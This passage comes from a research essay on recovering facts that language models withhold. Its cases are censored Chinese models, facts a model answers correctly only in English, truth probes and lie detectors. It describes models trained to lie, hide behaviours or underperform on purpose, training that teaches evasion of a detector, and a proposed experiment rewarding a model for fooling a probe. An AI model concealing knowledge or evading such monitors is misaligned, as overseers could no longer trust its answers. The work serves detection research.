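The most striking result is the rise from 26.5% to 73.2% in the smaller model. The honesty data consisted of conversations in which a model is asked whether its previous answer was honest and replies truthfully. The larger Qwen model wrote the replies, and the conversations had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the training can't have taught the smaller model about Charter 08. The smaller model must already have known most of the facts it recovered.

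Some of the reference facts are easy to guess. One is that videos of a violent police operation in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely on social media. A model that only became more likely to criticise the police might well add this even if it had learned nothing about the videos.

The evidence is also about the facts as a group, so if the model never states a particular fact, a researcher can't tell whether the model is withholding it or doesn't know it. In the cross-language tests, a model that answers "Ottawa" in English often enough shows that it knows that particular fact. A researcher could get closer to that standard with models trained to withhold by scoring each method only on facts that the same model has stated correctly under some other method.

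No method removed all the falsehoods, but some of those that remained may have been ordinary mistakes. With the best method, 5.6% of replies from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, contradicted at least one reference fact. The rate for GPT-4.1 mini, which had supplied the reference facts, was 3.9%, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ordinary error fits the smaller Qwen model less well, since it still contradicted a fifth of the facts after honesty training.

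It is less clear why the methods work. Filling the prompt with random chat conversations or training on ordinary chat data also made the larger Qwen model more honest. When the team replaced the answers in that training data with ones from a DeepSeek model, most of the benefit disappeared, so the original answers may have moved the model away from the values behind the censorship. A method may therefore score well on this test by disrupting censorship, whether or not it encourages honesty.

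### Models judging their own answers

The same team also tested whether the models could recognise their own falsehoods. They showed each model its earlier replies as if another model had written them, and asked it whether the replies were accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful replies the model flags and the share of truthful replies it accepts, so guessing gives 50%.

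The larger Qwen model scored 86.3%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 91.8% on the same replies. The smaller one scored 83.2%, compared with GPT-4.1 mini's 96.3%. The smaller Qwen model flagged 95.5% of its untruthful replies but also 29% of its truthful ones. The 29% figure is very uncertain because, judging from the percentages, it appears to be based on only about 31 replies.

Asking a model directly about its own last reply worked much less well. The smaller model reported inaccuracies in 20.5% of its untruthful replies and 51.6% of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing. Yet it could identify the same falsehoods when it seemed to be judging another model.

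This is good evidence that the models have relevant knowledge, but they may not know each fact. Casademunt and colleagues also found that the larger Chinese models could produce many more examples of censored questions with their official answers. A model that recognises the official line could mark a reply as inaccurate because of its tone, without knowing what really happened.

The probe results raise a similar doubt. The team trained probes on pairs that repeated the same true statement, once with an instruction to be accurate and once with an instruction to be inaccurate. On the censored replies, the probes' balanced accuracy was 71.3% for the larger model and 82.7% for the smaller one. Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But on TruthfulQA the same probes had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.53, close to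 guessing. The probes may be detecting something other than truth in the censored replies, such as evasiveness.

### How the kinds of test case compare

The table sets language-divergent facts beside these two kinds of test case and Mallen and colleagues' quirky models.

| | Language-divergent facts | Quirky models | Secret-keeping models | Censored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the failure arose** | By accident, in ordinary training | Fine-tuning on a rule that produces errors | Fine-tuning to use a secret and deny it | Developers' training to avoid subjects |
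| **Evidence that the model knows** | It answers correctly in another language | It answers correctly when the prompt names Alice | It does well on tasks that require the secret | It sometimes answers correctly, and more often after unrelated training |
| **Does anything oppose disclosure?** | No | No, though training rewards the wrong answer | Yes | Yes |
| **Number of cases** | Probably thousands per model | 12 sets of questions | Three settings with a few secrets each | 90 questions, over 1,500 facts |
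| **Could narrow training distort the results?** | No | Yes | Yes, though unrelated data reduces the risk | Less likely, but the censorship training is not public |

The number of facts in a test can overstate how much evidence it provides. The 1,500 facts about censored subjects come from 90 questions, and a model that becomes willing to discuss Liu Xiaobo will probably reveal a dozen of the facts at once. This is partly why the 73.2% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Language-divergent facts are more independent, but a single cause, such as misreading names in an unfamiliar script, can still produce many of them.

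Language-divergent facts can't test whether a method works on a model trained to withhold what it knows, because the model hasn't been trained to withhold these facts. Censored models have been trained to withhold, but there is weaker evidence about what they know. It would be useful to have cases with both trained withholding and stronger evidence of knowledge, in which a model states a fact in English but has been trained not to state it in Chinese.

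### Censorship that changes with the language

Some models do censor much more in Chinese. The US standards agency NIST examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on average, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, tested four Chinese models on the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. The topics ranged from food to press freedom. Another model judged whether material about China or its official positions had replaced the answer. The table shows how often, in per cent, this happened on the ten most sensitive topics.

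| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 |

CEIAS asked each question once in each language, using a service that passes requests to various providers, which may add their own instructions. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern. Neither study measured whether the answers were factually correct. An answer about Australian foreign policy that drifts into praising China's has failed, even though it may contain no false statements.

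The results for GLM-5 suggest that tests in English can miss a good deal of censorship. Casademunt and colleagues found that the GLM and Kimi models answered their questions fairly honestly, and the examples they published are in English. The same questions in Chinese might give a very different result.

Censorship can also take a different form in each language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models refused political requests outright in English but deflected more in Chinese, so a count of refusals alone would understate the censorship in Chinese. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) counted both refusals and omissions by 14 models in the six official languages of the United Nations, and found that censorship was mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

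In other models, the censorship doesn't depend on the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek's R1 model censors political questions in several languages, and that models trained on its outputs do too. The Qwen3 models made false statements even in English. Facts that a model suppresses in every language can't be English-only cases.

### A language gap without suppression

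A model can also give more official-sounding answers in Chinese because of its training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public training collection matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, but as much as 24% of those that mention political leaders or institutions.

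The team then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 6,400 such documents. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on state media is therefore enough to change a model's answers, even if nobody trains it to avoid anything.

Commercial American models show the pattern one would expect if this had happened to them. Human judges who compared answers to the same questions found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government than the English one in 75.3% of cases. In a separate comparison by an AI judge, the figures ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*), although nobody has suggested that Anthropic trains Claude to hide facts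 from people who write in Chinese.

The effect could be stronger in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. If a Chinese model gives a false answer in Uyghur about detention camps in Xinjiang, it may be deliberately withholding what it knows, but it may also have misunderstood the question or learned the official account.

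### Separating language failures from suppression

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared refusals in Chinese and English to help separate these causes. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, the four models developed in China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five less than 3%. If the training text were responsible, each model should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The models did, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between the models developed in China and the others. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions.

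Pan and Xu conclude that government rules are probably an important cause, though their study can't prove it. The comparison between languages works only if censorship training affects both languages about equally, and the results for GLM-5 make this doubtful. Chinese regulators require developers to show that their models answer sensitive questions acceptably. If developers test this mostly in Chinese, the training could itself produce a large gap between the languages.

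False answers are harder to interpret than refusals. One Chinese model in the study described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Training may have taught the model to avoid the truth about him, or its training data may have included so little about him in Chinese that it made something up. Pan and Xu note that censorship of the Chinese internet leaves gaps in models' training data.

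To separate the causes, a researcher could compare sensitive facts with neutral ones that are about equally well known, such as the dates of a censored protest and of a flood. Suppose a model gets 70% of the sensitive facts wrong in Chinese and 30% wrong in English, but gets 25% and 15% of the neutral facts wrong. The language gap is 40 points for sensitive facts and 10 for neutral ones, so ordinary language failures probably explain about 10 of the 40 points. The other 30 could come from suppression or state media.

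If the developer has also released the version of the model from before chat training, the researcher can test it on the same facts. That version was trained on nearly all the same text, including the state media, but hasn't been trained to respond as an assistant. If it can complete a Chinese sentence with the date of the protest and the finished model can't, the later training is the likely cause. Comparing the finished model with an American one would be less informative, because the two were probably trained on different Chinese text.

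The researcher can also put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, as in ECLeKTic, but with the passage in Chinese. If the model still avoids the date, failed retrieval isn't the reason. The researcher would have to run the same check on neutral facts to make sure the model can use such passages at all.

A researcher can also keep the language fixed and change only the subject. Liu and colleagues wrote political requests that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused much more often when the names were Chinese than when they were American or invented. Poor command of the language can't explain this, since the rest of the text was the same. When asked in Chinese to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, the models could tell mere criticism from attempts to organise people, even though they refused some requests of both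 kinds.

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, provides more direct evidence of suppression within one language. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Mandarin about 646 sensitive topics. According to CEIAS's summary, the model included sensitive facts in its reasoning but reworded or omitted them in its final answer.

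Nobody seems to have assembled a set of facts that a model gives in English but suppresses in Chinese. The 90 questions about censored subjects would be a reasonable starting point. A researcher could translate them, narrow them to questions with a single answer, such as a name or a date, and put them to GLM-5 many times in both languages. Suppose the model reliably gives the date of a protest in English but avoids giving it in Chinese, even when the prompt contains the date. The researcher would then know that the model has the fact and that something other than a language failure keeps it from answering in Chinese.

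## What results on language cases say about deliberate withholding

A truth probe might pick "Ottawa" over "Toronto" in Chinese, and do equally well on hundreds of other facts that the model gets right only in English, yet still miss a fact that the model has learned to hide. A probe that fails on the Chinese questions may still be worth keeping.

### Why a success may not carry over

Ordinary training never rewards LLaMA2 for answering "Toronto", but training a model to withhold a fact does reward the false or evasive answer. This can mislead a probe in a way that wouldn't show up when testing it on facts the model gets right in English but wrong in other languages.

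*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports two experiments on truth probes. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model assigns the false answer a higher probability. In the compliance test, the prompt asks the model to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. A good truth probe should rank the right answer higher in both tests. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

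| What the researchers trained the probe on | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| Similar statements as a chat model's replies | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Facts that a model gets right in English but wrong in another language resemble the likelihood test. The model assigns "Toronto" a higher probability than "Ottawa", but neither answer violates an instruction. The first three probes might therefore do very well on such facts and still favour the false answer when the model is instructed, or perhaps trained, to give it.

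A rule about brackets only roughly approximates training to conceal. The team also had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and tested the probes on true and false replies under the same character prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.328, but the second probe in the table still reached 0.885, so failing the compliance test doesn't guarantee failure in more natural settings. The fourth probe, whose training data included true answers that break an instruction, reached 0.976.

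A model that makes accidental mistakes in Chinese doesn't adapt to the probe. That could change if developers used the probe's output to decide which answers to reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that such training can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The detector in that study relied partly on how a response was worded, so carefully chosen words could fool it. Tests on language-divergent facts show how well a method works before any such training, and it might work less well afterward.

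The tester also knows that asking in English gets the right answer. If a model hid a fact in every language and under every wording, nobody could show that it knew the fact or use it as a test case. Tests that use models trained to lie have the same limitation. As *Did you lie?* points out, proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can detect in some setting. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), for example, elicits a model's beliefs separately and compares them with what it says under pressure to lie. All these tests leave out the best-hidden knowledge, and language-divergent facts are among the least hidden, since an ordinary question in English reveals them.

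Finally, deliberate withholding may suppress the answer in a different part of the model. In late-loss cases, the model loses the answer in the last layers, as it switches to Chinese. A model trained to withhold might instead detect a forbidden subject in its early layers and never retrieve the fact. A probe that reads the layers just before the switch would then not find the answer.

Training can also change how a model represents truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* fitted new truth probes to Llama 3.3 70B after several kinds of training and compared their directions with the original probe's. After simple training on answers written in character, the average cosine similarity was 0.82. It fell to 0.40 after training that gave the model a character's values and outlook. After training on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave more broadly, it was about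 0.58, though the original probe still detected the resulting changes in what the model treated as true. Researchers who train a model to conceal something should therefore check whether the old probe still separates ordinary true and false statements.

### When people already know the answer

A different problem is that the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, agrees with the direct translator on questions that people answer correctly, as Christiano and colleagues point out. A probe that returns "Ottawa" might therefore be reading either what the model believes or what it thinks people believe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) likewise acknowledges that truth probes in general may respond to how commonly people hold a belief.

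One reply is to test the probe on the false-belief facts, which the model gets wrong in every language. If the probe returns "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, it isn't tracking what well-informed people believe.

But this reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A human simulator has to rely on what the model thinks people believe. A model that is sure about Sydney will probably expect well-informed people to say Sydney too, so both reporters would again give the same answer. Even when the model's belief is false, it may still match what the model thinks people believe.

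Common misconceptions would make a better test. The researcher could ask the model in English what the capital of Australia is, and then what most people think it is. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" and then "Sydney", but gets the capital wrong when asked in Chinese. A probe that returns "Canberra" in Chinese is not picking up the model's prediction of what most people believe. It could still be picking up the model's prediction of what an expert would say, so the researcher would also have to ask what experts think the capital is.

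There is some evidence that models represent truth and popular belief separately. The role-playing study compared false claims that people in a historical figure's time would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that they would have rejected. The direction separating the two groups was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

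But the separation isn't perfect. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the historically accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 after simple character training. The training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. The probe may be responding partly to how plausible a claim sounds, or to whether many people once believed it.

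*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes a more direct check, in which the prompt says a character privately believes a false equation, such as 7 × 6 = 13. Several probes ranked the correct answer higher every time. The probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC of only 0.62, so the character's belief seems to have influenced it.

Another reply is to use facts that the tester doesn't know. This can rule out a reporter that simulates the tester, but not one that simulates somebody who knows the answer. For example, the tester could apply the method to the founding dates of obscure organisations and look up the answers only afterwards. A reporter that simulates the tester would have to guess, but one that simulates the person who wrote the article from which the model learned the date would be right. Because language-divergent facts mostly come from text that people wrote, they can't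 show what a method would do on a question that no human can answer.

### A theorem about training on behaviour

Friedl and colleagues prove that this ambiguity also affects attempts to train a model to be honest. They describe the world as a set of variables that influence one another, such as sunshine and temperature, and they describe an agent's beliefs as its own, possibly mistaken, model of those influences. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable *Y*. After observing *o*, its answer *y* is honest if

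Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*,

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own beliefs. In other words, an honest agent gives its best guess, even if that guess is wrong.

The definition of honesty assumes that the agent has a single set of beliefs. It fits LLaMA2 poorly, because the model's best guess about Canada's capital seems to depend on the language of the question. If asking in Chinese really makes "Toronto" its best guess, that answer is honest by this definition, even though the model has stored the correct one.

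The theorem covers the situation where an evaluator rewards the agent for giving the answer the evaluator thinks most probable. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. They also assume the agent is capable enough to earn the highest possible reward in every training situation.

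If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, the agent gets the most reward by repeating them, so every agent this capable will be dishonest. The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in the training data but miss a subtle bug in a harder one.

The proof compares an agent that aims to say what is most probably true with one that aims to say what the evaluator would say. During training, both agents give the same answers and earn the same reward, so a training procedure that does not favour one of two equally rewarded agents may produce either. When the engineer later misses a bug, the second agent will call the program correct. So no such procedure that judges agents only by their behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

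The theorem assumes that training has no bias toward particular solutions, but real training does, since neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. That bias might favour honesty if reporting a belief is simpler than predicting an evaluator, or it might favour the simulator. A developer therefore can't be certain that training will produce honesty, but could still have good reason to think it the more likely result.

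*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that uses only behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the reward for accepting a wrong sum varied accordingly from 0.5 to 1.5, while the reward for rejecting it was 1. They then told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a description it had never seen in training. The model accepted 22% of wrong sums, compared with 48% after the same training without descriptions.

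The nine runs differed only in their random seed. In six, the model responded strongly to the description, while in the other three it kept agreeing with the user. Even the successful runs don't show whether the model was reporting its own belief or working out what a strict examiner would say, because everyone knows the answers to these sums.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal states. If a developer could read the model's beliefs from those states, the developer could reward answers that match the beliefs, and training would no longer treat the two agents equally. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability for future work.

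However, the developer would first need a probe that reads the model's beliefs. If researchers train it on statements that people have labelled correctly, the original ambiguity returns, because a probe for truth and a probe for human belief fit those labels equally well. The ambiguity may be easier to deal with here. Researchers can add popular misconceptions to the training data, and they can use a linear probe, which finds only what the model represents in a fairly simple way. Neither approach guarantees that the probe will track truth on questions no human can answer.

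### Whether a failure carries over

Whether a method that fails on language cases would also fail on deliberate withholding depends on how the method is supposed to work. It seems reasonable to argue that it would, since it couldn't recover a fact even when the model wasn't withholding it.

Failure on language cases is fairly strong evidence against a probe meant to read the fact itself. If the probe works on Chinese facts the model gets right but can't find "Ottawa" in a late-loss case, where the answer was active inside the model, there is little reason to trust it to find an answer the model is deliberately withholding.

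A probe's failure on a language case is much weaker evidence that it would fail on deliberate withholding if the case is a non-retrieval one, because a withheld fact may be active when a language-divergent one isn't. One of the models in *Did you lie?* hides its belief that the user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate a diary-like sentence into French, the model chooses the feminine forms, so it is clearly using that belief. A probe that finds nothing in a non-retrieval case might work well on that model.

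The argument fails for methods that encourage honesty. LLaMA2 would presumably still answer "Toronto" if the prompt told it never to lie, because it isn't hiding the right answer. Yet training on unrelated honesty data nearly tripled the share of facts that Casademunt and colleagues recovered from the smaller Qwen model. A developer who tested methods only on facts that a model gets right in English but wrong in other languages might have discarded one of the best methods.

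Methods that stop a model from refusing can't be expected to help LLaMA2 either, because it already answers the question about Canada readily. Casademunt and colleagues also tested one such method, "abliteration", which removes the direction associated with refusal from a model's weights.

A lie detector may be right to find nothing when a model answers wrongly in another language but correctly in English. *Did you lie?* counts a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context, but notes that some earlier work requires only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context. By that looser standard, LLaMA2's answer "Toronto" would be a lie, since the model gives the right answer in English. The stricter standard suits detectors better because they look for signs of lying in the computation that produced the reply.

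The table shows what each result would suggest about facts that a model deliberately withholds.

| Kind of method | Success on language-divergent facts | Failure on language-divergent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer from hidden states | Some evidence that it would work | A bad sign if the answer was active |
| Helps the model recall facts | Weak evidence, since a withheld fact may need no help | Weak evidence against it |
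| Encourages honesty or prevents refusal | Suggests that it also improves recall or translation | Almost no evidence |
| Detects lies | Probably false alarms, if it flags the errors | The right result, if it flags nothing |

### Screening methods and setting thresholds

Language-divergent facts would be useful even if results on them didn't carry over well to deliberate withholding. A team with 30 versions of a probe could test them all on late-loss cases from many subjects and languages before training a model to conceal anything. The team could then drop the versions that can't find an active answer and focus on the rest.

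They would also help with setting thresholds. A lie detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Small mistakes here can matter a great deal. An earlier study reported that a deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. When *Did you lie?* repeated the work and corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%.

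Researchers often set a lie detector's threshold using ordinary chat replies, few of which are likely to be false statements by a model that has stored the truth. A wrong answer in one language to a question the model gets right in English is such a statement, and nothing suggests an intention to deceive. Testing a detector on these answers would show how often it wrongly flags an accidental error as a lie.

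The difference could be large. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies and 5,000 are accidental errors of this kind. Its detector flags 80 of the lies and 1% of ordinary replies. If it also flags 1% of the accidental errors, about 7% of the flagged replies are lies. If it flags 30% of them, only about 3% are lies, and accidental errors cause most of the false alarms. A company that set the detector's threshold using ordinary chat would not know about this problem in advance.

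The same cases would help show what a detector responds to. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) distinguishes models that conceal something (liars) from models that believe what they say (fanatics), and its probes tend to miss the fanatics. One probe could separate the two while the model was writing, but only after it was calibrated on a richer set of scenarios, with some of the text formatted as thoughts. A model that momentarily believes "Toronto" in Chinese is closer to a fanatic than a liar. A large set of such errors could show whether a probe's apparent success at detecting lies depends on a few calibration examples.

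### Comparisons between told, trained and censored models

Nobody seems to have tested the same methods both on facts a model gets right in English but wrong in other languages and on facts it deliberately withholds. But researchers have compared other kinds of test case, and their findings suggest that even closely related kinds can give different results.

*Did you lie?* compares models told to lie with models trained to lie. For the second group, two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters were trained to hide seven kinds of behaviour, such as inventing academic citations about AI safety, giving 13 trained models in all. These models discuss the behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. The detectors were fitted separately to each model, so the results don't depend on using a probe made for a different one. The table gives median scores. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy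 depends on the chosen threshold.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on statements after instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

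The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC fell only to 0.75. Its scores still contained useful information, and part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited them.

Training was also not the only cause of the decline. When the team told untrained models to hide the user's gender, the first and third detectors were again close to chance in balanced accuracy, so they seem to work poorly on this kind of secret however it arises. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the models that had only received instructions, so training is a likelier cause of its decline. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the team had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

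*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with probes detecting sabotage effectively and catching deception that models don't put into words. The models tested include some fine-tuned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. This resembles a language gap, with the trigger in place of Chinese, except that these models were trained to make the errors.

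Casademunt and colleagues took methods that had worked on models trained to keep secrets and tried them on censored models. In earlier work, having a model write the user's next message had often revealed its secret. On the two Qwen models, this made the answers less honest than they were with no method applied. Having the model continue plain text, without the usual chat format, worked very well, and it also worked on three much larger Chinese models. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features that are easier to interpret, had helped uncover hidden objectives in earlier studies but revealed little about the censored facts.

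So a method that works on one kind of deliberate withholding may not work on another. But both the model and the kind of secret varied in these comparisons, so it is hard to say which caused the difference in results.

### The same methods on the same model

A better experiment would use the same model throughout. Qwen3 32B would be a reasonable choice because its weights are public, it works in many languages, and it is censored. The researcher would collect facts that the model gets right only in English, and censored facts that it has stated correctly under at least one method.

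For the trained cases, the researcher would take neutral facts that the model gets right in both English and Chinese, and train a copy to give wrong answers about them in Chinese only. This seems feasible, because the models in *Did you lie?* that deliberately do badly at maths do so only in English, and they reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The trained and accidental errors would then involve the same languages and question format, and the researcher could check what the model knows in the same way for both. The model would probably know the trained facts better, since the original model gets them right in Chinese, so the researcher should match the two groups on how familiar the facts are and how often the model answers correctly in English.

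Every method should choose between the right answer and the model's usual wrong one. The researcher would tune layers, strengths and thresholds using language-divergent facts, then keep them fixed for the other groups. Otherwise, the experiment would show only that each method can be adjusted to each kind of case. Then repeating the experiment with settings tuned separately for each group would show how much of any decline comes from the settings.

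The researcher should also repeat the test of accidental errors on the trained copy. Suppose a probe's recovery score on these errors is 0.70 in the original model and 0.65 in the copy, but its score on the facts the copy has learned to hide is 0.25. The general effects of fine-tuning then explain only a small part of the decline, and the probe has a specific problem with the hidden facts. If the score on accidental errors also fell to 0.25, training would probably have changed the hidden states enough to require a new probe.

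A researcher can test whether language-divergent facts predict which methods work best by ranking the methods on each group and comparing the rankings. With ten methods, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely by chance, and ten versions of one probe shouldn't count as ten methods. The researcher should also compare probes with probes and prompts with prompts, because differences between types of method can lower the overall correlation. For example, honesty training could do nothing for accidental errors but work very well on censored facts, which would lower the correlation even if the probes ranked the same in both groups.

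In a final stage, the researcher would continue training the copy to hide its facts, now also rewarding it when the probe picks the wrong answer, and record how quickly the recovery score falls. Two probes that do equally well on accidental errors might differ greatly on this test. If one fails after a few hundred training steps and the other still works after many thousands, the second is the better choice for a model that might learn to conceal things.
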